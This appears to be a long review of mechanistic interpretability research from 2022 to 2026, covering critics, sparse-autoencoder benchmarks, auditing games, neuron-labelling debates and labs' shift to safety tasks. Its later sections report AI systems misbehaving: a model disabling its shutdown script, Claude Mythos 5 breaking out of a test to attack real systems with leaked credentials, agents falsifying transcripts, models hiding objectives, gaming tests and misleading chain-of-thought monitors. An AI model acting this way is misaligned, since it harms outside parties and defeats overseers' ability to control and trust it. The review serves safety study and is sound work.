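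The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues nearly quadrupled in 2025, and applications to MATS more than doubled between its seventh and tenth cohorts. But MATS covers all of AI safety, and interest in AI as a whole grew in these years. The paper count is a more direct measure of interest in interpretability, though a conference paper usually takes many months from idea to publication, so Amodei's essay and the Action Plan probably came too late to inspire most of the 2025 papers. Golden Gate Claude came early enough, but so did Google's *Gemma Scope*, which gave researchers tools as well as a reason to be interested.

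The field's growth may also have led to the publicity. Anthropic could release Golden Gate Claude only because it had already spent years on the research, and Amodei had a team to hire for and a start-up investment to explain. Companies tend to publicise what they have already decided to fund, so publicity and growth would rise together even if the publicity persuaded nobody.

There is a stronger case that public attention affected funding from outside the field. Goodfire announced its seed round 12 weeks after Golden Gate Claude, and investors without a technical background could understand a chatbot that kept bringing up a bridge more easily than a paper on autoencoders. However, Goodfire's founders were already experienced, and investors may have been talking to them before Golden Gate Claude's release in May. The link is easier to trace in government, because DARPA cites the Action Plan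 directly, but AI Forge still had no active projects more than a year after the White House published the plan.

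## Whether the methods deliver: critics, comparisons and re-examined examples, 2022 to 2026

By 2023 some people working on AI safety were arguing that mechanistic interpretability had attracted more recruits and prestige than its results deserved. When researchers later compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools, the simpler tools often performed better. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the field's best-known examples, announced that he and his colleagues had misread them.

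### What the critics argued

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, published *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* in February 2023. He argued that a real explanation of a network should help an engineer do something useful, such as finding a planted fault, better than other tools can. In his view, researchers instead tended to accept explanations that seemed plausible and test them on tiny networks or hand-picked examples. People also still had to think of the right hypothesis about a mechanism, which is the hardest step, so success on a toy problem was weak evidence that the approach would work on a large model.

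Casper also trained two small networks on secret rules and challenged readers to work out the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published solutions to both that May. Their solutions are a good reply to the suspicion that reverse engineering only confirms what researchers already believe, but they don't address the complaint about scale. Casper was still dissatisfied a year later. He had written down what he expected from Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet before it was published. The study did what he had thought most likely, but it did not beat other tools at a practical task.

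Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety in France, went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published in August 2023. He worked through Neel Nanda's long 2022 list of ways interpretability might make AI safer and rejected most of them. His best argument was that an auditor who wants to certify that a model isn't deceptive has to rule out every mechanism that could produce deception, including ones nobody has imagined. Understanding a third of the model isn't enough, because the problem could be in the rest. Segerie thought other research would reduce the risk sooner, and worried that too many newcomers to AI safety were going into interpretability.

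Nanda later conceded much of this. In a May 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he wrote that the field was unlikely to produce a dependable test for deception. He thought no other method would either, so developers should combine several imperfect ones. He considered checks on a model's internals useful because they can fail in different ways from checks on its behaviour. This is a convincing case for doing some interpretability, but a much weaker one for doing as much as the field was doing. Accepting it also means giving up the hope of certifying a model as safe.

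Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* the same month. They compared language models to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour nobody can work out from a list of their parts. They doubted that anyone could compress a model's weights, which may fill a terabyte, into an explanation a person could grasp. They cited DeepMind's long effort to explain how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The team identified attention heads that did this, but its explanation held only partly when the answers were labelled with random letters instead of A to D.

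In 2019 Chris Olah expected an explanation of a model to be as long as the Linux kernel. No programmer holds the whole kernel in mind at once, but programmers can still search and repair it. An explanation that covers only one behaviour can also be useful. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to study broad patterns of activation, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks had helped to develop. This also involves looking inside the model, so the disagreement is about the level at which to look.

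### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which reported the kind of test Casper wanted. Several of its authors had helped build *Gemma Scope*, so they had good reason to hope that sparse autoencoders would outperform the alternatives.

The task was to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. The team trained ordinary linear probes on the activations themselves. It trained other classifiers on features from a sparse autoencoder, varying how many features a classifier could use. It then tested both kinds on new requests similar to those in training and on requests unlike them, including jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training).

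The linear probes were almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, a classifier did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probes on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information relevant to harm.

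That verdict rested on one task, but researchers at MIT reached a similar one with 113 datasets. They looked for conditions in which the features should help, such as scarce or wrongly labelled training data, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. Google DeepMind's team explained its turn to more practical work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team later made a similar move, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

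A second comparison concerned steering, the technique behind Golden Gate Claude. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark from Stanford, gave each method a concept and an instruction. The method had to make a Gemma 2 model follow the instruction while bringing in the concept. Another language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, c, for following the instruction, i, and for fluency, f. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three marks:

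score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer marked 2, 1 and 2 therefore scores 1.5, and one with a zero in any category scores zero. Golden Gate Claude would often have scored poorly on this measure.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, with an average score of about 0.89. LoRA, a form of retraining that adds a small set of new weights, scored about 0.6. Sparse autoencoders scored about 0.17, lower than the score of about 0.24 for a simpler method that subtracts the average activations on ordinary text from those on text about the concept. A representation engineering technique scored slightly lower than the autoencoders, so the result does not support Hendrycks's alternative either.

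The autoencoders depended on labels that a language model had written for their features, based mostly on the text that activates them. A feature that responds to text about a subject won't necessarily make a model write about it. *Steering LLMs?*, a reply published in May 2026, labelled and selected features differently and found that sparse autoencoders then performed about as well as LoRA. This is a large improvement, and it means that bad labels were partly responsible for the autoencoders' low scores in the original comparison. But LoRA had scored well below a plain request in the prompt. Chris Potts of Stanford, who had advised two of the benchmark's creators, responded with the lyrics to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a song that mocks sparse autoencoders in one verse and rival causal methods in the next.

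These tests all started with a concept someone had already named, so a defender can object that they leave out the main promise of unlabelled features, which is to reveal what nobody thought to look for. Checking whether the features do this requires a different test.

### A search for a hidden objective

Anthropic ran such a test and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). The test was a much larger version of the auditing game that Olah's team had played at OpenAI.

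The organisers first gave a language model a hidden objective. Companies often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores the first one's answers. The organisers invented a list of 52 flaws in such a reward model, for example that it gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They trained the language model on made-up documents describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them and conceal why. It also began to exploit flaws on the list that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model and not just separate habits.

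Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and could use sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, as a customer would.

The three teams with full access all found the objective, and the fourth did not. The successful teams used a mixture of autoencoder features, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing its objective. Features related to flaws in reward models gave some investigators useful leads, and the training data was important to all three teams because it contained documents describing those flaws.

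This game is some of the best evidence for the practical value of interpretability, because the investigators had to find a problem that nobody had described to them. It is less clear how much the features contributed. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, and no team had the data without the weights, so the game can't separate their effects. A real model with a bad objective is also unlikely to have a document in its training data that explicitly states its objective. A fairer trial of interpretability would give several teams the weights but no training data, and let only half of them use features.

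### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2025 researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that these also produced features that seemed interpretable. The usual overall scores, such as how well a language model can describe the features, often did not distinguish trained networks from random ones. Some saliency maps had failed the same kind of test in 2018.

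Still, some features of trained models clearly reflect something the model learned. Random networks may score well because text already has a structure of many rare properties, and they pass much of it on. A high score may therefore be partly due to the text rather than the model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues generally from such cases. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the scan with the standard methods of the time. Some spots in the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. A scan contains thousands of spots, and a test that is wrong 5% of the time will pick out about 50 of every 1,000 by chance. The neuroscientists wanted to show that people who run so many tests have to correct for these chance results.

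The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model whose weights the researchers had set at random. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Many did, and a simple probe could predict the answer better than chance. A standard correction removes the correlations, but the probe's success is real and so harder to dismiss. Different words still produce different activations in a random network, so a probe can learn which activations go with bad reviews even though the network has learned nothing about reviews.

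The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights, or on other versions that lack the supposed mechanism. A small number of these can be enough. If the real network beats all of 20 such versions, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats as a deeper problem the possibility that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. Random controls can't fix this. If a network can reach an answer by either of two routes, one researcher might isolate the first, show that it produces the answer by itself and declare the behaviour explained, while another does the same with the second. The backup heads in GPT-2 small were an example of such redundancy. Exhaustive searches of small networks have found many different circuits that each explain the same behaviour, even after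 researchers kept only the simplest ones.

Someone who thinks that a network really implements one particular algorithm can reply that more evidence will eventually single it out. The paper accepts this, but recommends that researchers either show that their evidence does so or report all the remaining explanations. It also recommends estimating uncertainty, which circuits papers seldom do.

This criticism applies less to Anthropic's Dallas and Austin experiment, because a random network would not have produced its result, although the experiment did not rule out other routes to the same answer. The criticism is more damaging to studies that show only that a feature has a sensible name or that a probe works.

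### The cat and the car, again

The field's standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things also has a rival explanation. In *Zoom In*, Cammarata and his coauthors concluded that the cats and car fronts that activate one InceptionV1 neuron have nothing relevant in common. On October 15, 2026, Cammarata, by then at the start-up Goodfire, published an essay rejecting that conclusion. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both.

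The second example was the car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, which the team had taken as a sign of superposition. If they were right, some later neuron should recover the car feature from those neurons, but Cammarata says none does. He now thinks the network grouped the dogs by pose and added the car to that group through ordinary generalisation. He and Olah had found this circuit in 2019. He never saw another like it and knows of no other published example.

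A V shape is easier to believe in after someone has pointed it out, and the team had once been just as sure that no such shape existed. The researchers had better evidence for the curve neurons, which they tested with simple drawings. A similar test here would check whether the neuron responds strongly to a V on its own but not to cats and cars without the shape.

Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from networks he trained himself. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable, which he blames on flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. When he added design improvements that have since become common, keeping the network's size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

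He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This counts against superposition in these networks, because packing unrelated features together to save space should have made the smallest networks the most confusing. Other people can check the result by training their own networks. Language models may not behave the same way, because they have to represent far more than the contents of photographs.

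Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the neurons that still seem to have several meanings. In this process, a neuron branches out from one meaning into related ones during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It later detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected two unrelated things.

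### Ninety per cent of neurons

Cammarata then studied Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. A neuron in such a model can take large positive or large negative values. He calls these two sides poles and counts them separately. In a preliminary audit, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained.

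OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata had started, found only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The tools, the models and the definition of success have all changed since, so comparing this figure with the 90% doesn't show how much each change contributed. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how far down into weak activations the judge looks and on what the judge counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He included a figure mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

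The essay caused a stir. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported that Sam Altman had praised it and that a researcher at OpenAI called it a "major moment in scientific history". People who study interpretability were cooler. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, gives three of their replies:

- Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and that it did not make the underlying problems any easier.
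- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture.
- Nanda found the work interesting but did not think that it changed the big picture much.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thought the claim stretched the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agreed that some readers had got carried away, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

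He had also promised technical results, which appeared on November 10. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, or experts.

The team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Where the neuron was strongly active, predictions based on the description restored 73% of the recoverable performance lost by removing it. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a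 collection of ten billion tokens.

These are much better tests than asking whether a label looks right. But the 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responded only to "can't stop", a description that covered every "stop" might still pass. The 73% is more informative because it measures the neuron's effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic, which is a more modest claim than the title of Cammarata's essay.

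Nobody had repeated the 90% audit by early December, but two outside studies bear on the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. Jasmine Shone was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and Lisa Dunlap works for the company. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For instance, one neuron in a Llama model pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only what activates it.

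inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how many neurons a model needs. The study measured this in 23 models with public weights, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which fits Goodfire's result. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

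The study also found that Goodfire's headline figure of 92.2% leaves out a sub-network that is always switched on. With that sub-network included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%, although it needs only 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study to test the 90% claim itself.

### From labels to explanations

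Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons a person can label, while Hilton's is the share of a model's workings that anyone understands. Someone could label every neuron and still not understand how the model works. In the circuits group's comparison with a compiled program, labelling the neurons restores the variable names, but somebody still has to read the code to work out what it does.

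The Gemma figures show roughly how long the program is. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token comes to about 4,600 per layer. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 autoencoder features were active on a token at the point in the model that it examined. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and the autoencoder lost more of the model's performance, but it shows how learned features were supposed to shorten explanations. Using neurons avoids the errors that a second network introduces but leaves many more parts to follow.

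There may be ways to reduce the number of neurons. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful to the model, as inneratom-ai acknowledges. A single behaviour probably doesn't need all the neurons a model uses to predict text in general. Facts are harder to reduce to a few neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

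Labels also depend on the text used to observe the neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but returned to the reasons Anthropic's team gave for this research in 2021, including that models do unexpected things in new situations and that a good account of the mechanism might let people anticipate this. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text might fail in those situations. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the results carry over to the strongest models either, because the companies keep those models' designs secret.

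Casper would ask whether labelled neurons are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and effects, without training anything. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had similarly done worse than probes. At steering, the neurons roughly matched trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by retraining it.

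The most interesting result was about "unlearning", in which developers retrain a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Wrong answers in a test don't show that the knowledge is gone, because a model can give them while still containing it. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after the retraining and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

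## Why the largest teams turned from full understanding to safety tasks, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. Both teams now choose most of their research for its use in making models safer, either current ones or those of the next year or two.

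### What changed at Google DeepMind

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues gave disappointing results with sparse autoencoders as one reason for their team's decision. The team had spent much of 2024 on these tools and judged them mainly by their reconstruction error, although nobody could say how low the error had to be before the features were useful. In hindsight, the team thought it had learned much more from trying the features on practical tasks.

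AI had also changed. The behaviours that worried safety researchers now involved large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments, and most existing techniques struggled with these. Interpretability had produced some useful results, but all from a very incomplete understanding of the model, and near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. Nanda had already said in his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

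The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that was associated with being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simple direction. The altered model differs slightly from the one customers use, so the 8% is only a rough estimate, but it was a good reason to doubt the original result.

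### North Stars and proxy tasks

DeepMind's researchers now start most projects from a "North Star", a goal that would directly help make advanced AI safe, such as catching a model that is secretly working against its developers. Because they can't study future models, they choose a "proxy task" that they can measure on a current one. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had moved closer to the North Star.

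A proxy can still mislead researchers. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly plans to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss a more careful deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how the task differs from the goal. It also allows tasks about understanding, such as the game in which auditors searched for a model's hidden objective, or testing an explanation by using it to make a prediction that might fail.

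The team still does exploratory projects driven by curiosity, within limits. These projects should start in a realistic setting, which usually excludes toy models and GPT-2 small, the models on which many people in the field learned their skills. The team aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. It considers it a bad sign if researchers can't eventually use what they found to do something measurable.

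The team also tells researchers to try the simplest methods first, and in its own study of shutdown resistance it never had to examine the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, and a message warned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

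This is good science because the team replaced an alarming interpretation with a simpler one and tested it. The team admits that the work isn't mechanistic interpretability, but argues that its members' skills matter more than the name of their field.

### Anthropic's new priorities

In his December 3, 2026 update, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had historically focused on a long-term plan to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had moved towards work that could help safety researchers immediately or within six to 18 months. This period includes most of 2027, the year by which Dario Amodei wanted interpretability to detect most problems in models. The team also studies how models think at levels above their individual parts.

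One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Developers had relied on a model's chain of thought to notice bad intentions. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at reasoning silently, and that OpenAI had found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

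Another reason is that models had started to do damage. Some had attacked real computer systems, and some had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needed to find out why, which often depended on what a model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey's team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour.

The older research continues. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May included a study of which features will steer a model's behaviour, and the June edition described a new kind of sparse autoencoder. Anthropic also gives researchers more freedom than DeepMind recommends. Lindsey told DeepMind's team that he found measurable tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research.

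### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, one of Anthropic's new tools, which translates a model's activations into words that the model may never write. The lens works on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token.

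1. The researchers take the stream at one layer and one position in a text. They calculate how a tiny change to each number there would alter each number in the final layer, at the same position and at every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. They repeat this for many positions in 1,000 texts and average the tables. This produces one table, J, for each layer.
3. To read an activation, h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, which turns the final layer into a probability for every token.

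In symbols:

J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in h)

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, W converts them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The researchers then look at the tokens with the highest scores.

Averaging across texts separates what an activation generally tends to make the model say from its effect in one text. Suppose a small change to the stream raises the score of "danger" by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 in three texts. The average is 0.6, so "danger" appears in the lens. If the same change shifts the score of "bridge" by 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4, the average is zero and "bridge" does not appear.

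An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the last step directly to activations from the middle of the model. This assumes that all layers represent information in the same way, and the output is often nonsense for earlier layers. The Jacobian lens is meant to correct for the differences between layers.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model just counted. But the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", and also "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out bad behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code.

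Gurnee and colleagues also made a much larger claim, that the representations found by the lens play a role in language models similar to that of a "global workspace" in the human brain. Some neuroscientists think the brain has such a workspace, a small store of information that many processes share and that people can report and reason with. When the researchers suppressed these representations, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They did not claim that models have the same structure as the brain, and they took no position on whether models have experiences.

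The researchers also used the idea to train a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the related representations largely reversed the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a list of suggestive words, because they predicted the effect from their theory and then removed its supposed cause.

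The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the model. *A review of Anthropic's Global Workspace paper* points out that the lens shows what a model represents but not how the model computed it. In the terms of the early circuits work, it finds something like features but does not explain the circuits.

Outside tests have given mixed results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't refute the findings on Claude, but it counts against the idea that the J-lens is better for every model.

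An improved version, the J++ lens, appeared in October. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explained in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in a text produce very noisy rates of change, which spoil the average. They sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, calculated a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combined these with learned weights, which mostly discarded the bad clusters. The J++ lens also calculates the rates of change by a better method and filters out spurious words. It still has one table per layer, so researchers can use it in place of the original. In the developers' own tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

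### Why Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation that used internal evidence to study a serious incident. During a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's system and find a secret. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

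The model repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and described the incident as closer to an operational failure. Anthropic later decided that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

The best evidence against the model's account came from experiments on its behaviour. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only 1% of its actions. In another experiment, the investigators returned to the point just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that it might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it continued with the plan just as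 often. Telling it plainly that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

The investigators then looked inside the model, mainly with natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Rebuilding works only if the description carries information about the activation, but the training does not directly reward truth, so the first copy can also make things up.

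Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 points. At 44 of them (19%), the description of its activations indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text suggested this. A second tool found signs of uncertainty in 11.6% of the positions where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

The investigators also asked the model whether it was doing harm. In 103 of the 2,430 replies that denied this (4%), the descriptions consistently suggested that the model was rationalising. Anthropic pointed out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification" might simply summarise the text.

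A check on a second model involved in a similar incident was a little more informative. In 210 replies, that model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and 10 of those replies showed signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign of rationalisation in replies where the model stopped. But if the comparison was only with the other 15 replies in which the model said it would not attack, finding none means little, because at the same rate fewer than one of the 15 would be expected to show such signs.

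Anthropic called the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own. It trusted the model's writing and its answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Interpretability therefore supported a conclusion that already had other, better evidence. Anthropic also searched the training data and could not find a single root cause. Before the release, it had reported internal signs that Mythos 5 knew its reckless actions were wrong, but its audit gave no warning of an incident this severe.

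One result does support Lindsey's case for looking inside models. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads the chain of thought would have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated. A monitor that reads activations might be harder to mislead this way, but the investigation did not include a test of one.

Anthropic has since published a second investigation of Mythos 5, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 test runs.

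Such investigations are still unusual. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, mostly the agents' own written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts examined by the evaluation group METR contained small falsifications. METR's 91-page report does not mention activations or interpretability, and the investigators could not run the main model.

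### The case for the older aim

Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's sparse autoencoder work, kept pursuing full understanding by a different method. In November 2025 he and his OpenAI colleagues described language models trained with most of their weights set to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person can follow a whole computation. In one task, for example, a model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies the answer to the end. The circuits for such tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

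These models are much less efficient than ordinary ones, and the OpenAI researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. But they avoid a basic problem with sparse autoencoders, which give the researcher only an imperfect copy of the model to study. In an essay published days after DeepMind's, Gao compared understanding a mechanism to using a debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing. He also argued that such understanding is more likely to apply to future models that differ greatly from current ones.

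Goodfire also continues to pursue full understanding. It wants to design models deliberately, and Nick Cammarata's essay argues that their neurons are already readable. The company works on near-term safety too, which suggests that a well-funded company can do both. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) used probes to detect when a model was cheating to get a high score.

Other defenders worry about requiring every project to prove its practical value. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has to compete with methods that take fewer resources and look only at a model's behaviour, so research survives by winning that comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. The paper also objects to natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may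 be false. The Mythos 5 investigation shows that this is a real difficulty.

A commenter on DeepMind's essay argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries, so a demand for results within ten years might have discouraged them. DeepMind's team accepted that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wanted part of the field to continue it, but thought researchers already did too much of it because they enjoy it. Famous successes are also weak evidence that undirected research is a good policy, because people who followed their curiosity and found nothing are mostly forgotten.

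### Retreat, maturity or haste

Nanda's team at DeepMind gave up the goal of full understanding partly for lack of time, but also because a promising approach had proved less useful than expected. The team concluded that full understanding was far off, though it did not say it was impossible.

Short timelines also mattered. DeepMind's central claim rests on the assumption that AI with broadly human abilities may arrive fairly soon, in which case the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. Someone who expects decades of progress, or a completely different kind of AI, has more reason to prefer basic research. Anthropic mostly cited urgent needs, so its change looks more like a response to events than a judgment on the older aim of full understanding.

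The case that the field has matured is strongest where its methods do something simpler ones can't, as with the correction to Sonnet 4.5's test results. Another example is a benchmark in which AI agents had to diagnose a deliberately misaligned model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those without, and could succeed even without the model's training data. In the 2025 auditing game, by contrast, all the winning teams had the data. But researchers had planted these faults, and in the shutdown study and the Mythos 5 investigation, most of the useful evidence came from text and behaviour. The case for maturity will be much stronger if internal evidence begins to settle real investigations that other evidence leaves open.

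University groups have no models to release, so their choices could help show whether the companies changed course because they were short of time or because full understanding looked too difficult. If university groups continue with reverse engineering and the companies later adopt their methods, the companies were probably right to leave the slow work to others for a while. If academics abandon it as well, the goal probably looked too difficult, although funders who now demand practical results may push them the same way. Gao's models offer a more direct test. If researchers can make them a hundred times larger and still follow the circuits, full understanding will seem much more achievable than it did to DeepMind in 2025.
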